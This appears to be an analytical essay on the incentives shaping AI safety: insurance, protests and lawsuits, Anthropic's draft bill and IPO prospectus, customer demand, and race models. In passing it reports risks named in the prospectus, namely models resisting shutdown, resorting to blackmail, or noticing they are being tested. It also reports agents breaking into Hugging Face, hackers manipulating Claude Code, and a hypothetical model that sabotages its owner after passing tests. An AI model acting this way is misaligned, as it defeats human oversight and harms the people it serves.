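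These exclusions mainly affect businesses that use AI, but a bank that cannot insure itself against a chatbot's mistakes may ask the developer to pay for them. The developers also have too little insurance. A month earlier, the *Financial Times* had reported that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for AI risks, though one of its sources said the figure was lower. It also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had considered setting aside investors' money for legal claims.

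Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks when insurance makes a company more careful than it would otherwise be. It might do so partly because a company cannot lose more than it owns. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion, and one of its models has a 1 per cent chance of doing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the company's expected loss is at most $1 billion. A $2 billion safeguard that removed the risk would be well worth it for society but a bad investment for shareholders. An insurer that had to pay for all the damage would require the safeguard or charge a higher premium without it.

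Insurance can also make a company less careful, because the insurer will pay for its accidents. Economists call this moral hazard. Trout argues that insurance reduces harm overall only when the insurer's inspections, prices and conditions more than offset moral hazard. He cites critics who have found insurers underpricing risks to win customers, or rewarding clients for superficial compliance.

Trout expects insurance to help most with catastrophes that strike people who are not the company's customers. Unhappy customers can leave, so the market already gives a company some reason to protect them. Ordinary policies tend to exclude catastrophes, however, so he does not expect this benefit to arise by default. He proposes a law requiring the few largest developers to buy catastrophe cover from one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which is owned by its policyholders. Members of a mutual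 pay for one another's accidents, so each would have a reason to want the others inspected. The law would also bar a company from meeting the requirement by setting up its own insurer.

Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, though he says it did not fund the research. No insurer could pay for a trillion-dollar disaster either, which is a harder problem for his proposal. The United States faced this problem with nuclear power, and in 1957 the Price-Anderson Act capped the industry's liability at the most insurance it could obtain. Kierans and colleagues observe that the cap did not limit how much harm an accident could do. An insurer whose payouts are capped has little reason to care about damage above the cap.

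### Protest at Anthropic's flotation

Protesters gathered outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters twice during the week of its initial public offering in November 2026. On Tuesday, members of the group StopAI sang about the AI race, according to KALW's *Protestors gathered in San Francisco ahead of Anthropic's IPO this week* (2026). On Thursday, when the shares began trading, people protested in San Francisco and New York, and four people were arrested in San Francisco, according to KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO*.

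Africanews' *US* (2026) describes protesters' placards calling for a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems make themselves more capable without human help. The protesters also wanted strict regulation and a guarantee that humans would stay in control. The share sale went ahead, and investors were enthusiastic. KALW had reported an expected valuation of more than $1 trillion.

Research on earlier campaigns suggests that this was a hard target. Eesley and Lenox (2006) studied more than 600 protests, boycotts, lawsuits and other actions by environmental campaigners against American firms between 1971 and 2003. They refined the theory of stakeholder salience by considering a group's power relative to that of the firm it targets, and by separating the legitimacy of its request from the legitimacy of the group. A small group has little power relative to a trillion-dollar company,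 and even AI company managers who respect the group are likely to consider a request to stop building more capable AI unacceptable.

Protesters may have more effect through voters. Bonardi and Keim note in *Corporate Political Strategies for Widely Salient Issues* that most people have no time to study most political questions, so they copy others who seem to know. They compare this with choosing a restaurant on a busy tourist street. The first diner relies on a guidebook, the second is influenced by seeing the first go in, and soon people follow the crowd whatever their own guidebooks say. In politics, experts and activists take a position first, reporters pass on what they say, and the early converts persuade their friends. This process can take years. Campaigners made the killing of dolphins by tuna fleets an issue in California in the 1980s, but it became a national issue only in the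 early 1990s.

Bonardi and Keim add that an issue becomes politically powerful only when voters settle on one or two policies. Critics of AI companies have asked for a pause, audits, liability and stronger state laws, among other things. A slogan like "Ban RSI" gives voters a single policy to support, which may be its main advantage. If voters settle on one policy, politicians will find it harder to leave the details to lobbyists. Africanews expects Anthropic to face tougher scrutiny from a Democratic-led Congress in 2027, so companies have a reason to get their own version of a law passed before then.

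### The White House and the Pentagon

The American government has also pressed companies to accept fewer limits. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* reports that President Trump has dismissed calls to slow AI development as "negative forces". On 29 September 2026, he and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a White House accord on "superintelligence". The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Nobody can enforce the accord in court, and the Associated Press described it as a promise to "self-police".

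The accord came two months after the Hugging Face breach and five weeks before the midterm elections, about when the theory of pre-emption would predict a new voluntary measure. Unusually, the government sponsored it. Both the companies and an administration that opposes binding rules can cite such an accord as proof that those rules are unnecessary. The accord may still have some legal effect, because a company that publicly says it follows the accord but doesn't could face the kind of deception claim that the states have brought against OpenAI.

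Anthropic held a $200 million contract with the Pentagon and was the first frontier company to put its models on classified networks. The Pentagon demanded the right to "all lawful use" of Claude, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. In March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally declared the company a supply-chain risk. His department ordered all Anthropic products off its systems within 180 days and told contractors not to use them in work for the department.

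Two courts have since reached opposite results under two different laws. On 27 August a federal court in California set aside one designation because the law behind it required an "adversary" to engage in sabotage or subversion, and Anthropic had only enforced the terms of its contract. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the judge also found the designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's public statements.

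On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. The second law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product's design or operation. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that Anthropic had done this when it trained Claude to refuse certain tasks, and that its motives did not matter. Most frontier companies train their models to refuse some requests. If the ruling stands, the government can treat that training as a security risk whenever it dislikes a refusal.

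Seventeen former national security officials made a similar argument when they asked the court to reconsider. They warned, in a brief quoted in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, that no company could keep its safety commitments if "any safeguard DOD dislikes" might lead to a designation. This is a prediction, and it is too early to say whether other companies have weakened their safeguards as a result.

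Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) judged a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The ban remains in force until Anthropic wins.

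The refusal is among the best evidence that Anthropic takes some of its limits seriously, because the company lost a contract and the goodwill of its own government as a result. The dispute also gave its managers a reason to fear any law that would let officials shut down a model.

### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026 *Politico* published a draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. It would have required frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and submit to regular independent evaluation. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, the government could stop a model only if there was an imminent danger of more than $1 billion of damage or more than 50 people being killed or severely injured. The danger also had to come from cyberattacks,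 biological weapons or a model that escaped its developer's control.

Even then, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to halt a model, and no other federal agency could halt one independently. Wiblin adds that the department would have to show that nothing less restrictive would work, that the judge would not have to defer to its opinion, and that an order would lapse after 45 days. The bill would also override state rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports, which make up much of what California, New York and Illinois had enacted.

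Anthropic's draft bill angered many of the company's usual supporters. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which two members of the House had introduced that summer. He thought the draft might make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is under current law. The blogger thezvi, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, suspected Anthropic of trying to get a weak law through in the last weeks of a Republican Congress. Anthropic would then be using a mild law, rather than a voluntary promise, to pre-empt a strict one.

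Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI was less critical, calling the bill "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier companies had offered. He preferred its rules on auditors to those in the FRONTIER Act. He agreed that the bill's emergency powers were weaker, but pointed out that a president who disliked a particular AI company could easily abuse stronger ones. Anthropic had reason to worry about such abuse after its dispute with the Pentagon.

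Wiblin accepts that this fear is reasonable but thinks it calls for a different remedy. If Anthropic distrusts the White House, it could leave the power to stop a model with the states, or let state attorneys general go to the federal court as well. This seems right, because a company worried only about abuse by the president would have no reason to weaken California too. The draft makes more sense if Anthropic also wanted protection from regulators in general, or thought Congress would pass nothing without an override of state law.

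The company's reply relied on the second explanation. Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, wrote a defence, which thezvi quotes in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said that the draft did not include everything Anthropic wanted, and that some members of Congress would not pass a safety law unless it limited regulation elsewhere. He also said Anthropic had always wanted any override of state law to be narrow and in exchange for a strong federal standard. Yeni Şafak notes that in June the company had said states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law". The two positions are consistent only if the draft counts as a strong federal law, which its critics dispute.

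Within four days of the leak, Anthropic had promised to revise the text. The critics had no votes or fines to threaten it with, but a safety-minded company wants their approval most. Wiblin believes companies give way to such criticism largely because they fear losing staff. The promised changes would let states set standards for independent evaluators and regulate whether a company is able to shut a model down. When Wiblin wrote, Anthropic had not offered to let states order a shutdown.

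## Customers, investors and the commercial case for safety

Governments, courts and campaigners mostly try to make unsafe conduct expensive. Customers and investors could instead make safe conduct profitable, which would give a company a reason to invest in safety even if nobody threatened it. Dario Amodei thinks they already do. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) reports his claim that Anthropic's commercial success follows from its goal of building safe AI, because businesses want models that they can easily control and understand. Spelled out, the business case has four premises:

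1. Unsafe models cost customers money.
2. Customers can tell which models are safer.
3. Customers pay more for safer models, or buy more of them.
4. The developer keeps enough of the extra money to cover the cost of the safety work.

If all four are true, even a developer that cares only about profit will invest in safety. It might still invest too little, or in the wrong kind of safety.

### Do customers choose on safety?

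Ordinary AI failures clearly harm the businesses that use the models. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$800 because its chatbot had wrongly told him that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. *Exploring the relationship between human-centric AI and firm idiosyncratic risks* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more expensive mistake at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which tried to cut 45 jobs in July 2025 after introducing an AI voice bot. The bank reversed the decision a month later, after customer satisfaction had fallen and costs had risen. Bad planning was at least as much to blame as the model. But a business that lets a model act on its records and payments has more to lose than one that uses it to draft emails, so failures will probably do more harm as companies hand over more work.

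The commercial case for safety is much weaker when the harm falls on someone other than the customer. In its prospectus, Anthropic described how a Chinese state-sponsored group manipulated Claude Code, the company's programming tool, in September 2025 and tried to break into roughly 30 targets, succeeding in a few cases, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. The attackers were the users and the harm fell on their victims, so Anthropic's ordinary customers had no commercial reason to ask for better safeguards.

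Customers can learn from using a model how often it makes common mistakes. A business that has 100,000 conversations a month with a model will see about 100 serious failures a month if they occur in one conversation in 1,000. If they occur in one in 10 million, it will wait more than eight years on average to see the first. For rare failures, customers have to rely on the developer's tests, but a model may realise that it is being tested. Anthropic called this "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety" in a draft prospectus quoted in Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. If Anthropic cannot fully assess its own models, its customers are unlikely to be able to. George Akerlof's 1970 paper on used cars showed that when buyers can't observe quality, they tend not to pay extra for it, so sellers have less reason to supply it.

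Anthropic's sales growth does not clearly support the third premise. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) reports that the number of customers paying at least $100,000 a year rose from just over 950 to more than 11,900 in the year to September 2026. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) links the company's growth to Claude Code. The customer count does not distinguish a bank that buys Claude because it writes good software from one that buys it out of trust in Anthropic.

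The breaches that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 allow a slightly better test of whether customers choose mainly on safety. If they did, both companies should have suffered in the third quarter, and OpenAI, whose breach was more serious, should have suffered more. Based on the figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, Anthropic's revenue rose by 47 per cent from the previous quarter, to $16.96 billion. That was a sharp slowdown, since revenue had more than doubled the quarter before. However, thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* attributes the slowdown mainly to a run of models that compared badly with rivals', and says that Anthropic struggled relative to OpenAI, which apparently had the better quarter despite its more serious breach.

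This is one blogger's interpretation of a noisy market, and some customers may have been slow to react. But others could leave at once. The Los Angeles Times reported that two customers that accounted for nearly a quarter of Anthropic's 2025 revenue had no long-term contracts. Better evidence would come from how businesses choose between models with similar ability and price but different safety records. Surveys would be less useful, because few purchasing managers would admit to not caring about safety.

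Some safety measures also put customers off. When businesses ask for control, they probably mean mostly that a model should reliably follow their instructions, and a model that does so is easier to sell. But refusing some instructions makes a model harder to sell to customers who want to give them, as happened with Anthropic and the Pentagon.

### How a developer can gain and still invest too little

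Even if customers would pay for safety, the developer might not receive enough of the money. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models when this happens. In the model, one developer sells access to its AI to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers' questions. This resembles Anthropic's business as Amodei described it in Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025), where he said that most of the company's revenue came from firms that build Claude into their own products.

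Events happen in a fixed order. The developer first decides how much to spend on safety training. It then bargains with each agency over the fee for access. Each agency can add safety training of its own, which helps nobody else, and finally the agencies decide how much to sell. The AI makes an agency cheaper to run, but it sometimes gives a traveller bad advice, and the agency pays for that in lost reputation or penalties. An agency's cost per sale is

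c = a + b/n^β

where n is the effective amount of safety training data and a is the cost with a perfectly trained model. The number b is the extra cost when n is only 1, and β determines how quickly that extra cost shrinks as the data grows.

Tsoy scales money so that the most anyone would pay for an agency's first sale is 1. An agency's price falls as it sells more. It also falls as its rivals sell more, to a degree set by γ, a number between 0 and 1 that is higher when travellers see the agencies as interchangeable. If there are m identical agencies, and each chooses its sales to maximise its profit given what the others sell, then each sells

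q = (1 − c)/(2 + γ(m − 1))

The profit on each sale also turns out to equal q, so an agency earns q² for each unit of market size.

In an example with invented numbers, the access fee and the cost of running the AI are both zero, and a = 0.2, b = 0.4, β = 0.5, m = 2 and γ = 0.5.

| Safety training data (n) | Cost per sale (c) | Sales per agency (q) | Profit per agency (q²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.24 | 0.304 | 0.0924 |
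| 400 | 0.22 | 0.312 | 0.0973 |
| 1,600 | 0.21 | 0.316 | 0.0999 |

Raising n from 100 to 400 units of data increases each agency's profit by about 5 per cent, before the cost of the data. The next fourfold increase requires 1,200 more units rather than 300, and adds only about half as much profit. Beyond some point, more safety training costs more than it earns, and that point depends on how much accidents cost the agencies.

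Competition between the two agencies strengthens the case for safety. If only one had the safer model, its cost would be 0.22 against its rival's 0.24. Its profit would be 0.0990, higher than if both had the safer model, because it would take business from its rival, and the rival's profit would fall to 0.0908. Each agency therefore has a reason to spend more on safety than would be best for the two together.

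The developer's incentive to invest in safety can be weaker. In Tsoy's basic version, the developer bears no accident costs and gains from safety only by charging higher fees. Suppose better training would cost the developer $8 million and raise the profits of two agencies by $5 million each, for a net gain of $2 million across the three companies. If bargaining gives the developer only half of each agency's gain, it will collect $5 million, which is less than the training costs, so it won't invest. The agencies would be better off sharing the cost, but they don't because each negotiates its own fee, and only after the developer has decided how much to invest.

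Tsoy concludes only that the developer *may* underinvest, since some factors encourage it to invest more. An agency with an inferior model would lose business to its rivals, so each agency will pay more for a better model than the industry as a whole gains from it. A developer's safety training also benefits every customer, so it becomes more worthwhile as the number of customers grows. With enough customers, the developer does all the safety training and the customers do none. That is encouraging for companies as large as OpenAI and Anthropic, but the way they charge is less encouraging. Tsoy finds that a developer invests less when it charges by the amount of text processed than when it charges a flat subscription, and NDTV Profit reports that Anthropic's revenue depends largely on customer usage.

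More importantly, Tsoy leaves catastrophic risk out of the model, which covers smaller errors that become steadily rarer as safety data accumulates. An AI system that behaved well in every test and then sabotaged its owner would not fit the formula. If someone used the same AI to start an epidemic, little of the damage would appear in the travel agencies' accounts. Tsoy's main welfare measure does not directly count even the harm accidents do to the agencies' own customers.

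Tsoy's model also leaves out time, so the developer never has to choose between finishing its safety work and releasing its AI before a rival does. Tsoy assumes that more safety data never makes the AI less useful. The model gives a respectable reason to expect developers to spend on reliability, but not to expect them to hold back a finished product because of a danger to the public.

### What Anthropic told its investors

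Investors had to consider that possibility when Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. The company raised $81.34 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic CEO Vows to Prioritize AI Safety Over Commercial Pressure*. Its prospectus, part of the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that Anthropic filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October, has 335 pages, of which 93 cover "risk factors". Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* compares this with 38 of more than 250 pages for SpaceX, which owns xAI and went public in June.

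Anthropic wrote in its IPO filing that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that models might resist shutdown or resort to blackmail to stay in operation, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. It added that models which help build their successors could pass on flaws that are hard to detect, and that new models might arrive too quickly for the company to evaluate them. Anthropic also said that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and could not guarantee to get them right.

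Many of these warnings conclude that Anthropic itself could be harmed. For example, development might outpace its safety measures, which could lead to accidents, regulation or a loss of reputation and so "could adversely affect our business". Because risk factors tell buyers how the shares might lose value, the document lists human extinction alongside difficulty keeping good staff. According to Boston 25 News, Anthropic also warned that a serious accident with any company's frontier model could provoke a backlash against the whole industry. If so, Anthropic has a financial reason to want its rivals to be careful, and its own safety spending cannot fully protect its shareholders.

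The Hindustan Times found that the draft disclosed less about what safety costs. Anthropic called the work "resource-intensive", said that the returns were unclear, and explained that it had to divide limited funds between safety, computing power and expensive staff. It gave no figure for safety spending. Separately, it had said that safety work took about 6 per cent of the computing power used for its AI research in one sample week in July. Yet Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus* reports that Anthropic held $112.4 billion in cash at the end of June, plus $19.3 billion in short-term investments. Computing power was harder to get than money, so how the company divides its chips reveals more about its priorities than how it divides its funds.

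Anthropic was much clearer about the value of new models. It told investors that its success depends largely on continuing to develop the most advanced and capable ones, and that failing to do so could hurt the business. thezvi reads the filing more strongly, to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it gets its models to improve their successors. On that reading, the company was describing the same process as a danger to the public and as the core of its business plan.

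The sales figures give a sense of how much revenue a company could lose by delaying a model for safety. Growth of 47 per cent in a quarter is about 14 per cent a month. If delaying a new model by a month had also delayed all of that growth by a month, Anthropic would have taken in roughly $700 million less in each month of the third quarter. The loss could be smaller, since existing models also attract new customers, or larger if customers left for a rival and did not return.

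By the end of September, Anthropic had committed to spending about $895.4 billion, almost all of it on computing and infrastructure. These payments are largely fixed, while its income varies with use, and the company warned that slow growth could strain its cash and even lead to defaults. A long pause in training in 2027 might leave it unable to pay for chips it had already ordered, whereas a pause in 2022 would mainly have delayed its work.

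### Why a warning is not a priority

A company would have good reason to print the warnings about catastrophe even if its leaders didn't care about safety. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy newly issued shares can sue if the registration statement contained an important falsehood or omitted something important that the law required. They need not prove the company meant to deceive. They can recover their losses up to the offering price, so Anthropic could in theory face claims for the entire $81.34 billion.

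Suppose a Claude model disables a hospital network next year and Anthropic's shares fall by half. A shareholder who sues, claiming he was misled about the danger, would have to explain why he ignored Anthropic's warnings about it. Courts have long held that specific warnings can defeat a claim that a company's optimistic statements about its future were misleading. Because the patients were not investors, the warnings would not protect Anthropic from their claims.

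Leaving out a warning might cost the company billions, while adding one takes only a paragraph, so lawyers include every risk they can think of. Jay Ritter, who studies IPOs at the University of Florida, told CBS News that sprawling lists of risks are common. Anthropic even included a warning about its stated purpose, which is to develop advanced AI for the benefit of humanity. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) quotes the company as writing, "We cannot assure you that we will achieve our Company Purpose".

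The protection has limits, so some disclosures are more informative than others. A company takes a legal risk if it describes something as a mere possibility when it knows it has already happened. In 2023 a federal appeals court let shareholders pursue such a claim against Facebook over the misuse of its users' data. Anthropic therefore had a legal reason to mention the Chinese hackers as well as the general possibility of hacking. Such facts help outsiders judge a company's exposure, but to learn about its priorities, an investor would want to know which profitable models it expects to delay or withhold, and for how long. thezvi thinks Anthropic played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, perhaps because it wanted to sound like a normal company.

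### What the share price can and cannot register

Anthropic sold its shares at $83. They opened at $111.50 and closed the first day at $97.17, 17 per cent above the offer price but 13 per cent below the opening price. The offer valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, the bottom of the range that people familiar with the matter had given Mint.

Neither the low valuation nor the first-day rise shows how much the danger worried investors. Anthropic's rise was ordinary, since American IPOs have gained nearly a fifth on average on their first day since 1980. The warnings about extinction had been in the newspapers since September, and investors were weighing them together with the losses, the growth and the spending commitments, so a single day's price cannot isolate the effect of the warnings.

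A share price is also a poor measure of the worst outcomes. thezvi observes that Anthropic's shares and bonds will perform identically if AI kills everyone. An investor comparing Anthropic with a supermarket chain can likewise ignore that possibility, however likely she thinks it is, because she would not live to benefit from either investment.

Investors have reason to care about smaller failures. Trevor Noren of the research firm Sage Road told the Los Angeles Times that the more immediate issue was what "model misbehavior" meant for Anthropic's ability to keep growing. Liu and colleagues offer some evidence that share prices reflect how carefully firms use AI. They searched 2.87 million patents of listed Chinese companies for inventions that keep people in charge of AI systems or make the systems easier to understand. Between 2015 and 2023, the share prices of firms with more of these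 patents fluctuated less for firm-specific reasons.

The finding is an association among firms in many industries. Few of these firms train anything like a frontier model, and careful firms may be steadier in other ways. Lower volatility also may not raise a company's share price, since an investor who holds shares in many companies can largely ignore swings that affect only one. Liu and colleagues also cite a jump in IBM's share price after it announced an AI partnership with strong governance features. IBM's partner was Anthropic, so investors may have been reacting to the prospect of IBM selling Claude rather than to the governance features.

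Ordinary shareholders cannot force Anthropic to hurry, because its founders keep 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters. Shareholders' influence comes from the company's need for money. Even with the proceeds of the flotation, Anthropic's cash and investments would cover only about a quarter of its commitments. Most of the rest will have to come from customers and, if sales fall short, from lenders and new investors. Prospective lenders can ask about the company's release schedule even though they have no vote.

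After the first day of trading, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that Anthropic's systems were safe, and said the company would not bend to business or political pressure. Now that Anthropic is listed, shareholders can sue over misleading public statements as well as over the prospectus, but American courts usually dismiss claims based on such general promises. thezvi read the filing as a narrower commitment to admit outside evaluators unilaterally but slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort. Yet Anthropic announced the delay of 30 November without waiting for its competitors to agree.

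## How competition between companies weakens or strengthens safety

If Anthropic delays a model for safety and OpenAI does not, OpenAI may win customers that Anthropic never gets back. Each company might prefer a slower and safer industry, yet hurry because slowing down alone would not slow the others. But competition can also strengthen safety, because a company that adopts a good safety practice may make its rivals look careless until they copy it.

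### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) mathematically models the pessimistic argument that competition weakens safety. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, a random number between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

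A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 1 − e if a rival succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and when e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In an example with two teams, enmity is 1, capability ranges from 0 to 1, and neither team knows its own capability or the other's. If both are completely safe, each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.5. If one team lowers its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 0.595 and its expected payoff to about 0.54. The other team has the same incentive, so they undercut each other until both reach a safety level of 0.5, where neither can gain by changing its safety level alone (a Nash equilibrium). Each team's expected payoff is then 0.25, half of what it was when both were safe, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent.

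If capability ranges from 0 to 2 instead, skill matters more and shortcuts matter less. The same cut in safety would lower a team's payoff slightly, so both teams stay completely safe. But this result depends on there being only two teams and on their ignorance. The table gives the chance of disaster when µ is 2 and e is 1, calculated from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
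|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams raise the danger because the extra risk a team takes matters to it only if it wins. A team wins half the time against one rival but only a fifth of the time against four. Cutting precautions a little improves its chances by about the same amount in both cases, so a team with more rivals has a stronger incentive to cut them.

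Knowing each other's capabilities is dangerous because teams can see when cutting safety would help them win. Suppose the leader has a capability of 1.2 and its rival 1.0, and both know this. If the leader chose a safety level above 0.2, the rival could overtake it by taking almost no precautions. The leader therefore lowers its safety level to 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. Teams that did not know how close the race was could not adjust their safety levels in this way.

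Neither result always holds. If each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters enough to the outcome, adding teams makes the race safer, because the winner is more likely to be a strong team that doesn't need to cut corners on safety.

### Prizes, repeated dealings and penalties

Three of the model's assumptions fit AI companies badly. First, the teams compete for a single prize, whereas companies earn money from a series of AI systems. Second, the teams compete only once, so they can't reward or punish each other's conduct. Third, a team that causes a disaster is no worse off than if a hated rival had won. A real company may lose customers, and it may face lawsuits, as OpenAI did after its agents broke into Hugging Face.

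*To regulate or not* (2019) relaxes the first two assumptions. Teams earn income in every round of development, in proportion to their speed, and an unsafe team earns nothing from its product if it is caught. Two safe teams split the market equally. If unsafe development is one and a half times as fast, a team that becomes unsafe while its rival stays safe takes 60 per cent, provided nobody catches it. Cheating therefore raises its expected income in that round only if the chance of detection is below one in six. Modest scrutiny can remove the temptation to cheat for immediate income, though the final prize could still make cheating worthwhile.

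*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) adds the risk that an unsafe firm loses everything. With its numbers, a safe firm facing a safe rival earns 59 on average. It could earn 121.6 if it turned unsafe and survived, so staying safe is better only if the chance of ruin is at least about 52 per cent. If both firms are unsafe, each earns 68 if it survives, while a firm that became safe alone would earn 5.4. It would switch only if the chance of ruin were above about 92 per cent.

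Between those two figures, two companies facing identical risks may both end up careful or both end up reckless, depending on what each expects of the other. This pattern is important, even though the percentages depend on invented payoffs and aren't estimates for OpenAI or Anthropic.

### The race to the top

Amodei calls the hopeful version of this competition, in which it strengthens safety, a "race to the top". A leading company publishes its safety techniques for others to use, and its responsible practices attract staff, customers and good publicity, which rivals then want too. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives an example from recruitment. When candidates join Anthropic because of a particular practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. He writes that after a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become much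 more interested in the practice.

Amodei has an obvious interest in believing this. thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* adds that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may exaggerate how much they care about the practice. Still, good researchers are scarce, so their preferences probably have some effect.

The spread of frontier safety policies is the usual evidence that one company's safety practices can lead competitors to adopt similar ones. When Anthropic (2026) announced the third version of its policy, it noted that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version, and that some companies had copied its filters against requests for help with biological weapons. But METR and the British government were also pressing for such policies, so it is hard to know how much Anthropic's example contributed.

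Embedded outside evaluators are a clearer case of one company matching another's safety promise. In September 2026 Amodei promised to give independent evaluators ongoing access to Anthropic, much like an employee's. Altman replied that OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. No law required either promise.

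CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. By mid-October, six METR employees had Anthropic computers, office space and access to internal systems, but not to customer data or model architecture. Anthropic could not veto METR's findings but could require narrow redactions, which METR could challenge in public. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three access tiers needed its approval to publish anything. thezvi concluded that the companies were doing something useful but had not delivered the full access they promised.

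This is roughly what one would expect if reputation drives the race to the top. A job candidate can easily find out whether a company has outside evaluators, but will rarely read the redaction clause. Rivals therefore have a strong reason to bring in outside evaluators too, but a weaker reason to offer them the same terms.

Amodei thinks a company can do more to raise other companies' safety standards if it leads the field, but he also thinks that leading speeds the field up. thezvi answers that a company can set an example from second place, and that even Anthropic's safety practices are still badly inadequate. Amodei agrees that a company can influence others without leading, but thinks the effect is weaker. The dispute is about how much extra influence over safety Anthropic gains by leading and how much it accelerates its competitors, neither of which anyone has measured.

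### The end of the unconditional pause

Anthropic's promise to pause was a harder test, since a rival that matched it could lose far more than it would by hiring evaluators. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023, which required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up. The pledge applied regardless of what other companies did. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that it covered both development and deployment.

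Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, made any delay by Anthropic depend on its competitors. The new promises, in an appendix, concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could bring about two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, in one year.

| What Anthropic knows about its rivals | What it now promises |
|---|---|
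| Clear evidence that none will soon have such a model | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that all who have or will soon have one can contain the risk | Delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |
| Strong evidence that one has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

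None of these promises requires Anthropic to delay when it has no clear lead and at least one serious rival is careless, which is when competitive pressure is greatest. If every company adopted the same rules, they could all race without breaking them.

Anthropic's main reason for easing its safety restrictions was a collective action problem. It argued that if it stopped development while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. The company admitted that this had not yet happened. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told *TIME* unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

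There were other reasons. Anthropic had found its capability thresholds much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not confidently say they were safe, but those results did not show that they were dangerous either. Laboratory trials took so long that better models had arrived by the time they ended. The US government had shown little interest in safety rules. The strongest safeguards might also be impossible for one company to implement alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report which found that security against the most capable state hackers was not currently possible and would probably need help from the national security agencies.

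Anthropic could have kept the pledge in name only by defining future safeguards so loosely that it could always comply, and it deserves some credit for refusing to. But it replaced a promise to stop with goals it describes as "not hard commitments".

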